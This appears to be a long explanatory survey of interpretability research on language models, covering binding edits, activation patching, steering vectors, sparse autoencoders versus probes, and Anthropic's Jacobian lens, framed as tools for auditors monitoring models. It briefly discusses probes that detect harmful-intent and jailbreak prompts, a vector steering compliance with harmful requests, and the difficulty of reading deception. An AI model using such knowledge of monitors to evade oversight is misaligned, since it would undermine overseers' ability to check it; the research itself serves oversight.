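Replacing a word in GPT-OSS-20b takes more than one subtraction and addition because, under the formula, each token's state also stores the tokens before it. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues edit the states at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop, using a different role at each. They do this in all 25 layers, for a total of 125 edited states, not counting those at the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt.

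They tested 31 types of edit on the model's six tasks, with 100 examples of each type. The mean accuracy was 90.3%. The paper's main text gives these ten results:

| Edit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Change how many times a Python function repeats a list | 100 |
| Change a letter in a list | 99 |
| Move an adjective within a sentence | 98.0 |
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
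| Change which list the function receives | 96 |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8 |
| Change which function the code calls | 95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2 |

These ten average about 96%. If each is one of the 31 types, the other 21 average about 87%, so at least one of those 21 scored lower than moving a prepositional phrase did. The model's own mistakes, especially on syllogisms, may explain part of the shortfall.

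McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits but changed only the states at the target word. Replacing a word still worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. The model seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word and to spread the sentence's structure over many tokens.

The edits might also work by changing a word's place in the sequence rather than its grammatical role. To check, the researchers paired sentences such as these:

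- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth, so that it describes the librarian. The moves differ grammatically because the librarian is the object of the first sentence but part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If only word order mattered, the edit calculated for one sentence would also work on the other. Edits worked on their own sentences in 94% to 100% of cases. On the partner sentence, 12 of the 16 success rates were 7% or lower, which is strong evidence that grammatical role matters. The other four, all with relative clauses, were between 38% and 61%, so order probably matters too.

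### Patching without a second sentence

*Activation patching* copies a state from one run of a model into another. In Zhang and McCoy's experiment, the model completes "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the …", and the patched state comes from a run on the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor". If that state encodes the subject, the model should answer "linguist".

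The formula predicts that the two states differ by W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject), so one can calculate the patch without running the model on the second text. Zhang and McCoy compared calculated and ordinary patches in every layer and at 14 token positions, scoring how far each patch moved the answer towards "linguist". The two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20b. Both kinds of patch affected the answer at the subject in early layers and at the final token in later ones.

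This close match is weaker evidence for binding than it seems. The calculated patch keeps most of a real state and changes only the part that depends on the subject. A lookup table of word-role pairs could predict the same difference.

### Tags that link words

Feng and colleagues' propositional probes use tags from an earlier experiment. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) calls these tags *binding ID vectors* and tests them by switching them.

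The model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. If each state is a word's vector plus a tag, subtracting the average state of first countries from the average state of second countries leaves the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" should switch the tags. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. This table gives LLaMA 30B's accuracy, in percent, judged by the original text:

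| Edit | Asked about first person | Asked about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Switch the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Switch the names' tags | 0 | 1 |
| Switch both | 97 | 99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

The fourth row is the most convincing because switching both sets of tags restores the right answers. If the edits simply damaged the states, two edits would do more harm than one.

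The tags also carried over between tasks. The model reached 88% accuracy with tags taken from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from short biographies. Guessing among the three people in the text would give 33%. Tags worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model linked words by a different mechanism.

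### Retrieval from longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt used texts that mention two or three people. Later researchers concluded that the model looks up an answer by its place in the list, such as "the second pair". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this explanation on lists of up to 20 groups.

The researchers design the test so that each possible mechanism would produce a different answer. The model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and must say what Tim loves. The researchers replace its state at the last token with the state from another text, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the model must say what Ann loves.

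| What the copied state passes on | Answer |
|---|---|
| The position asked about (second) | jam |
| The name asked about (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

The three mechanisms are called *positional*, *lexical* and *reflexive*, in that order. The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied state already contained the answer itself. To rule this out, the researchers used a second text whose answer, "cod", was missing from the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state from just before retrieval, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. The earlier state therefore held a pointer whose target was missing from the first text.

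Position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of a 20-group list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula that adds up the three mechanisms and makes the positional signal less precise in the middle of the list. Its predicted answer probabilities closely matched those of Gemma 2 2B, scoring 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

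The 2023 result was therefore correct for short texts but incomplete for longer ones. A monitoring tool that relied on position alone would pass a test with two people but fail on a list of 20. Filler text changed the mixture again, and 10,000 tokens of it removed nearly all the positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Other work suggests where these signals are. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds separate subspaces for order and for word identity in attention's queries and keys, which fits Dhayalkar's idea of attention as a soft form of unbinding. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) uses examples in which each person has a birthplace and a current home. Moving the model's internal state along two directions, one for the person and one for the relation,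 takes it across a grid of cells, and the model's answer changes at the cell boundaries.

These experiments still use simple, artificial texts. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies texts about boxes whose contents change places once. The paper acknowledges that natural text may involve other mechanisms and that its circuit may leave out backup components.

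### Colours and shapes in vision-language models

Models that process pictures face the binding problem whenever a scene contains several objects. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, edited concepts in three such models. If a and b are the vectors for red and blue, both of length 1, the edit is

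h′ = h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

With red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1) and h = (3, 1), the result is (0, 4). The edit removes all the red in the state and adds the same amount of blue, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength.

The researchers obtained the vectors in three ways. One was to train a probe. Another was to keep only the part of the probe's vector that fits a pattern of separate colours and shapes. The third was to average the states for images that contain the concept and subtract the overall average. They tested colour edits on 60 photographs, using vectors from computer-drawn shapes. They also replaced whole objects in drawn scenes, such as a red square with a blue triangle. An object edit counted as a success only if the model reported the new object and no longer reported the old one. The table gives success rates in percent:

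| Vector | Colour: Qwen | Colour: InternVL | Colour: Gemma | Object: Qwen | Object: InternVL | Object: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Restricted probe | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Average | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

The low scores for ordinary probes confirm that a direction can detect a concept but work poorly for adding it. The averages work well for colours, even though the photographs contain lighting and shades that the drawings lack.

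The vectors for whole objects also suggest why these models mix up objects. Two objects' vectors are more similar if the objects share any colour or shape, as expected if the vector for "red square" is roughly the sum of the vectors for "red" and "square". But when there are several objects, a plain sum doesn't record which colour goes with which shape (the binding problem), so the model has to record this in some other way, such as by their position in the image.

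Savietto and colleagues asked the models whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present among 2 to 40 shapes. Accuracy fell as the most similar other object became more similar to the target, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. These correlations are for groups of trials, so errors on single images are probably much harder to predict. The researchers did not change the overlap between vectors to see whether errors changed too, so objects that share features could be harder to tell apart for other reasons, including limits of the image encoder.

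### Steering with a single vector

The edits so far replace one item with another. Steering usually adds the same vector to the state for every input:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the concept vector and α is the strength. Researchers often make v by collecting pairs of texts, one that shows a trait and one that does not, and averaging the differences between the model's internal states on the two texts. They also use the average state for the positive examples alone, the direction in which the differences vary most, or features from a sparse autoencoder.

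Researchers usually choose a steering vector's layer and strength by trial and error. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tries many combinations and reports the best accuracy for each kind of vector, which reflects the vector's potential more than the accuracy a user could expect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning, in which a weak setting changes little and a strong one can degrade the model.

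Several studies measured this trade-off. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) steered Llama 3.2 1B on common-sense questions and school mathematics. Accuracy rose with α at first but began to fall at the highest setting, 0.5. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model to ask particular types of question. Stronger steering made the questions fit the intended type better but lowered their scores for fluency and format.

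Steering can greatly reduce the quality of a model's answers. Across the behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while answers obtained by prompting averaged about 80 and 88. Guide Labs saw a similar loss of quality when it steered Steerling-8B.

### Variable and reversed effects

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt for making steering vectors. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. Steering worked better when the activation differences in the training data pointed in similar directions.

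Averaging per-input differences into a steering vector can hide how much they vary. The differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) also average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the same steering vector is a poor match for either input.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who found that a model's tendency to choose "A" or "Yes" in the test format explained some of the variation in steering results. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, which suggests that the cause lies more in the datasets than in either model.

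*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more specific explanation for reversed effects. It made a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice tests of bias and safety. The vector favoured the correct answer when the model already gave that answer a higher probability, but favoured the wrong answer when that was the more probable one. It apparently strengthened whichever answer was already more probable. On a test that the model mostly gets right, this would look like a vector for correctness, so an engineer might discover the difference only on the questions the model gets wrong.

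### Steering several concepts at once

The simplest way to combine concepts is to add their vectors, each scaled by its own strength. This can fail when the vectors overlap. If "warm" is (1, 0) and "sycophantic" is (0.6, 0.8), adding two units of "warm" also adds 1.2 units in the sycophantic direction. Steering with (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to "sycophantic", removes the overlap but adds only 0.64 units of warmth instead of 1.

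*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that making vectors perpendicular reduced interference between them but did not eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy were especially hard to separate, probably because some training examples showed both. Perpendicular vectors can still interfere because later layers respond non-linearly to the combined state. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that adding several vectors at different layers can compound the disruption and make the output incoherent.

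There is also evidence that simply adding vectors can work. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combined vectors for output language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests, and found that they worked together reliably when each was applied at the right layer and strength. These three attributes have less in common than warmth and sycophancy, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

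### Why template edits succeed more often

The edits to GPT-OSS-20b worked about 90% of the time, while steering towards broad traits is much less reliable. One likely reason is that a template edit removes a known item before adding another. If the formula is accurate, the result resembles the state the model would produce for a different sentence. Steering adds a vector regardless of how much of the concept is already present, and a large α can push the state far from any that ordinary text would produce.

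A word is also easier to represent with one vector than a trait is. "Clever" is the same word in every sentence, but sycophancy can mean praising a bad poem or agreeing with a wrong date, and the changes needed to steer these behaviours may not share a direction. Deception, which auditors would most like to control, is probably more like sycophancy than like a single word. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that earlier work on personality found directions that were effective as probes but weaker for steering.

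Researchers also test template edits and steering differently. They fit and test template edits on the same kinds of sentence, and each edit has one correct result. Steering has to work on prompts that may look quite unlike the examples used to create the vector. Tan and colleagues found that steering had smaller effects when they added instructions that supported or opposed the behaviour.

The colour edits give some support to the first explanation. They also remove one concept and add another in equal amounts, and they worked on photographs even though the vectors came from drawings. But colours are simple and easy to check, so this result cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the concept. Researchers could separate them by applying both methods to the same trait in the same model, on both fixed templates and ordinary conversations.

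## Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers need labelled examples of a concept to train a probe for it or to compute a steering vector by averaging activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it might find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But training one takes far more compute, and since 2025 several groups have tested whether SAEs do any job better than the simpler methods.

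### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

An SAE has two parts. An encoder computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary, and a decoder adds up the features' vectors, each multiplied by its strength:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here h is the model's internal state, eᵢ is the vector that detects feature i, dᵢ is that feature's entry in the dictionary, and ĥ is the reconstructed state. Training adjusts the vectors and the constants to minimize

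‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer designs drop the second term. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers name the features after training, usually with a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose states have 2,304 numbers. For each feature in a sample, they showed GPT-4o mini up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description. Another GPT-4o mini model then read the description and guessed which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did. The feature's naming score is the share of correct guesses.

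Researchers turned to SAEs after a simpler method, interpreting one neuron at a time, failed. Anthropic (2023) noted that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image model Inception v1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping directions. If each state is a sum of a few concept vectors, then a dictionary of vectors that can rebuild every state from a few of its entries should contain those concept vectors.

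The loss favours short descriptions whether or not the model uses them. Suppose a model represents a red square as red + square, with red = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1). Using both features at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for red squares, (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds the same state at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. If red squares are common and the dictionary has room for another feature, training favours the single feature, even though the model combines two concepts.

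### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared 15 ways of detecting or steering concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took their concepts from the names of existing SAE features, 500 for each of four layers, and had GPT-4o mini write texts expressing each one. The supervised methods learned from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. The detection test included harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

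For steering, the models answered ordinary requests. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
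| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' method, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer the model with it. A difference of means is the model's average hidden state for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it.

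The detection scores are weaker evidence about the models' internal states than they seem. A word-counting classifier with no access to the model scored 0.914, presumably because GPT-4o mini's texts on a concept tend to contain characteristic words. The SAE features' low score of 0.695 also seems to come mostly from choosing them by name, since it rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose a feature.

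Better detection did not improve steering, though. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature. Prompting steered best by a wide margin. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the scores for SAE features and differences of means hardly changed. But prompting relies on the model following its instructions, so it cannot replace an internal edit when an engineer doubts that the model will.

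In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reran the steering test with better feature names. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each forum, they looked for features whose activity matched a tag, dropped those that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. These features steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

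The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, not the new ones. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the old ones. The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods had the same concepts and requests. The features nearly matched prompting at expressing the concept, which is good evidence that the tags describe what the features do. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from fluency and following the request. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model.

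### SAE features as inputs to probes

An SAE might still help train a probe. If its features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that uses the whole state. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page. To build each SAE probe, they ran the SAE on the state at the last token, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers, and fit a logistic regression to those features.

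The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw state and a small neural network, would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on test data. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. They also did no better than logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong.

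SAE probes also did no better than simpler methods on unfamiliar text. One feature, which detects the phrase "living room", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

Anthropic earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce one. In their tests, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over all tokens won on 19.6%, but the baselines in that comparison still used only the last token. When the baselines could also use every token, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

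SAE features did help to find faults in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one of the best features for telling them apart responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could succeed without learning anything about style. The SAE was a convenient way to find this fault, but the researchers later found it with an ordinary probe too, by running the probe over a large collection of text and looking at what it responded to most.

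### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on detecting users who ask a model for help causing harm, a task closer to an auditor's work. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding sentence. The final test used new datasets, jailbreaks and disguises.

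A linear probe on the state of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999 even on the new prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature failed to fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half of that gap.

The SAE causes part of the problem by discarding information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructed states instead of the real ones, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. Testing a reconstruction only on familiar prompts can therefore hide most of the loss.

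The baseline scored 0.999, so the test could hardly have shown SAEs to be better. The baseline also benefited from the SAE, because the team used it to find that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and corrected this before training either kind of probe. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the SAE's failure, including that the dictionary may lack the right features or that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They gave SAE research a lower priority, citing their own results and parallel work, including AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues' study, but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

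### How much a trained dictionary adds to a random one

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could detect a bad dictionary. They began with artificial states, each a sum of about 20 vectors from a known list of 3,200. When some vectors were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the states. One design recovered 43% of the true vectors. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common, although a concept that matters to an auditor may well be rare.

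They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. In the main comparison, each dictionary vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
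| Naming score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted dictionaries are less random than they seem, because training can still move each vector a long way towards a concept. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every concept is almost perpendicular to a random starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the dictionary completely, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Training therefore improves a dictionary, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the features are the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

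### The ranking in late 2026

If a researcher can name a concept and collect examples of it, simpler methods still work better. A probe or a difference of means detects the concept at least as well as an SAE, and prompting is the best way to steer the model. Jørgensen and Hansen narrowed the gap in steering but did not close it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models released in 2024, so the ranking could differ for newer models.

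SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for investigating worrying behaviour in its models, but adds that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations and that many features concern syntax or particular words. The company therefore tried an SAE that reads the average state over a whole conversation turn. In one test, the assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

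A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were less precise. Given the features for one of ten turns, the judge picked the right turn 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If an SAE found a model's own concepts, training it again from a different random start should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B from different random starts and found that only 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's states but doesn't completely list the features the model uses.

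In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features recur across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell between these two groups.

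Even after training on ten billion tokens, about 8% of features still almost never recurred. The design of the SAE mattered more than the amount of training. With the simple penalty on strengths, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE explained only 83% of the variation in the states, compared with 89% for the TopK version.

The number of features that may be active at once also affects stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. The paper also predicted fairly well which features would be stable using statistics from a single run (an AUC of 0.87), so a researcher could flag features likely to be unstable without training dozens of SAEs.

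Unstable features seem to matter less than stable ones. They mostly respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. But they aren't pure noise, because together they cover much the same region of the state space in each run, even though the individual features differ. If a model represents a concept as a circle, as with the days of the week, different runs may divide the circle at different points, in which case a researcher could trust the region but not the boundaries between its features.

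Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in a 2025 study, which Gerasimov and colleagues cite, that changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. This is a practical problem because two auditors with equally good dictionaries could describe the same state with different concepts, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

### Names that miss what a feature does

The naming score of 0.90 for ordinary SAEs overstates how reliable the names would be in ordinary text, where most features are rarely active. In the test, half of the passages activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active in 10 of 1,000 passages, and its name leads to the right guess for 90% of the passages that activate it and 90% of those that don't. A reader who relies on the name would expect the feature in 9 of the 10 passages that activate it, but also in 99 of the other 990. The feature would be active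 in only 9 of those 108 passages, or about one in twelve.

Some feature descriptions are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other descriptions are too broad. "Mentions of living rooms" was a fair description of the feature that failed on French, but it did not indicate that the feature only worked in English.

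A good name also does not show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some of the features got high naming scores. Hardly any of the features were stable across training runs, so repeating the training revealed a problem that the naming scores did not.

A dictionary could also have an excellent average naming score while explaining almost nothing. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most features represent rare, easily named word pairs, while a few features that nobody can interpret account for nearly all of the reconstruction. They recommend giving frequent features more weight in the average.

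### Whether a separate dictionary is needed

These difficulties would matter less if researchers could read the network's own neurons. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they mostly can. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it.

The evidence from image models comes from Inception v1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, and now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. Versions that differed 300-fold in size were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so one neuron might respond to many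 kinds of car where a larger network had several specialized neurons. Under superposition, smaller networks should instead pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

Cammarata also reinterprets the famous examples. In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. No later neuron uses that combination, so nothing suggests that the network was storing the feature there for later use. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

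Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that counts neuron "poles", apparently a neuron's positive and negative responses taken separately. About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Three years earlier, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools, newer models, and *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually adds related meanings as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

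The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These topics are reasonably related, but a weak response would not show an auditor which of them the model was representing. The figure also needs a control, such as the number of neurons in an untrained model that pass the same audit, because SAE features from a random network could receive convincing names.

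*Media Monitor* reports objections from three other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of AxBench's authors, considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the essay gives people an unrealistic idea of the field, and estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture.

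Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A researcher could know what makes each neuron respond without knowing how millions of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Whether auditors can do without probes and dictionaries depends on those combinations. In DeepMind's experiment, a probe that combined all the numbers in the state detected harmful intent almost perfectly, while a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. If no single neuron corresponds to harmful intent either, an auditor would still need a probe to find it, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

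## Concept readings in deployed models

When a deployed model does something strange, its developer usually has no labelled examples of the cause and may not know what to look for. Anthropic has built two tools for reading concepts in its Claude models in such cases. One lists words that an internal state makes the model more likely to say, and the other describes the state in sentences.

### The Jacobian lens

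The first tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change in a state would alter the model's output, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose someone slightly changes the state h at layer ℓ and token position t. The final-layer states at that position and at every later position t′ then change too. For small changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix describes it. This matrix is the *Jacobian*. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of h. Gurnee and colleagues calculate Jacobians on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and average them over texts and positions:

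J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by that layer's matrix, normalize the result, and multiply by the model's own output matrix W, which turns a final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h)

The reading is the list of tokens with the highest scores. Apart from the normalization, each score is the dot product of h with one row of the matrix WJ_ℓ. That row, called a J-lens vector, is a concept vector for one token.

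Averaging is needed because a concept affects the output differently in different texts. In this invented example, a researcher moves the state one unit in some direction and records what happens to the scores of two words:

| Text | Change for "spider" | Change for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Question about legs | 1 | 2 |
| Nursery rhyme | 1 | 0 |
| Question about wings | 1 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

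The direction makes "spider" more likely in every text, while its effects on "eight" cancel out across texts, so the J-lens associates the direction with "spider". For the same reason, the lens would miss a concept whose effects on every word cancel out this way.

TCAV, the test that linked stripes to zebras, also uses gradients, but a researcher has to supply examples of each concept. The J-lens needs no examples because it names concepts with words from the vocabulary. An older method, the *logit lens*, omits the Jacobian, as direct logit attribution does. The *tuned lens* trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. On a question that the model answers with "red" after first identifying Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments at the earlier of these layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from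 38% of the way through the model, long before the other two, because it had learned to predict the answer. The Hyperdimensional Probe may have the same fault.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a state has dimensions, so J-lens vectors can add up to almost any state in many ways. But only about 25 of them are active at above-chance levels at a typical position. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of all weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less.

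Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and every multiple of each point. In a plane with the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the J-space for k = 1 consists of three rays. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1), or the multiple (−1, 0). With k = 2, the same three vectors would cover the whole plane, so the J-space depends heavily on k. Because the J-space is not a subspace, no single matrix can extract the J-space part of a state, and researchers have to search for the combination of vectors that fits best.

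That part is small. It never explains more than 10% of the variation in the states, after allowing for what random vectors would explain.

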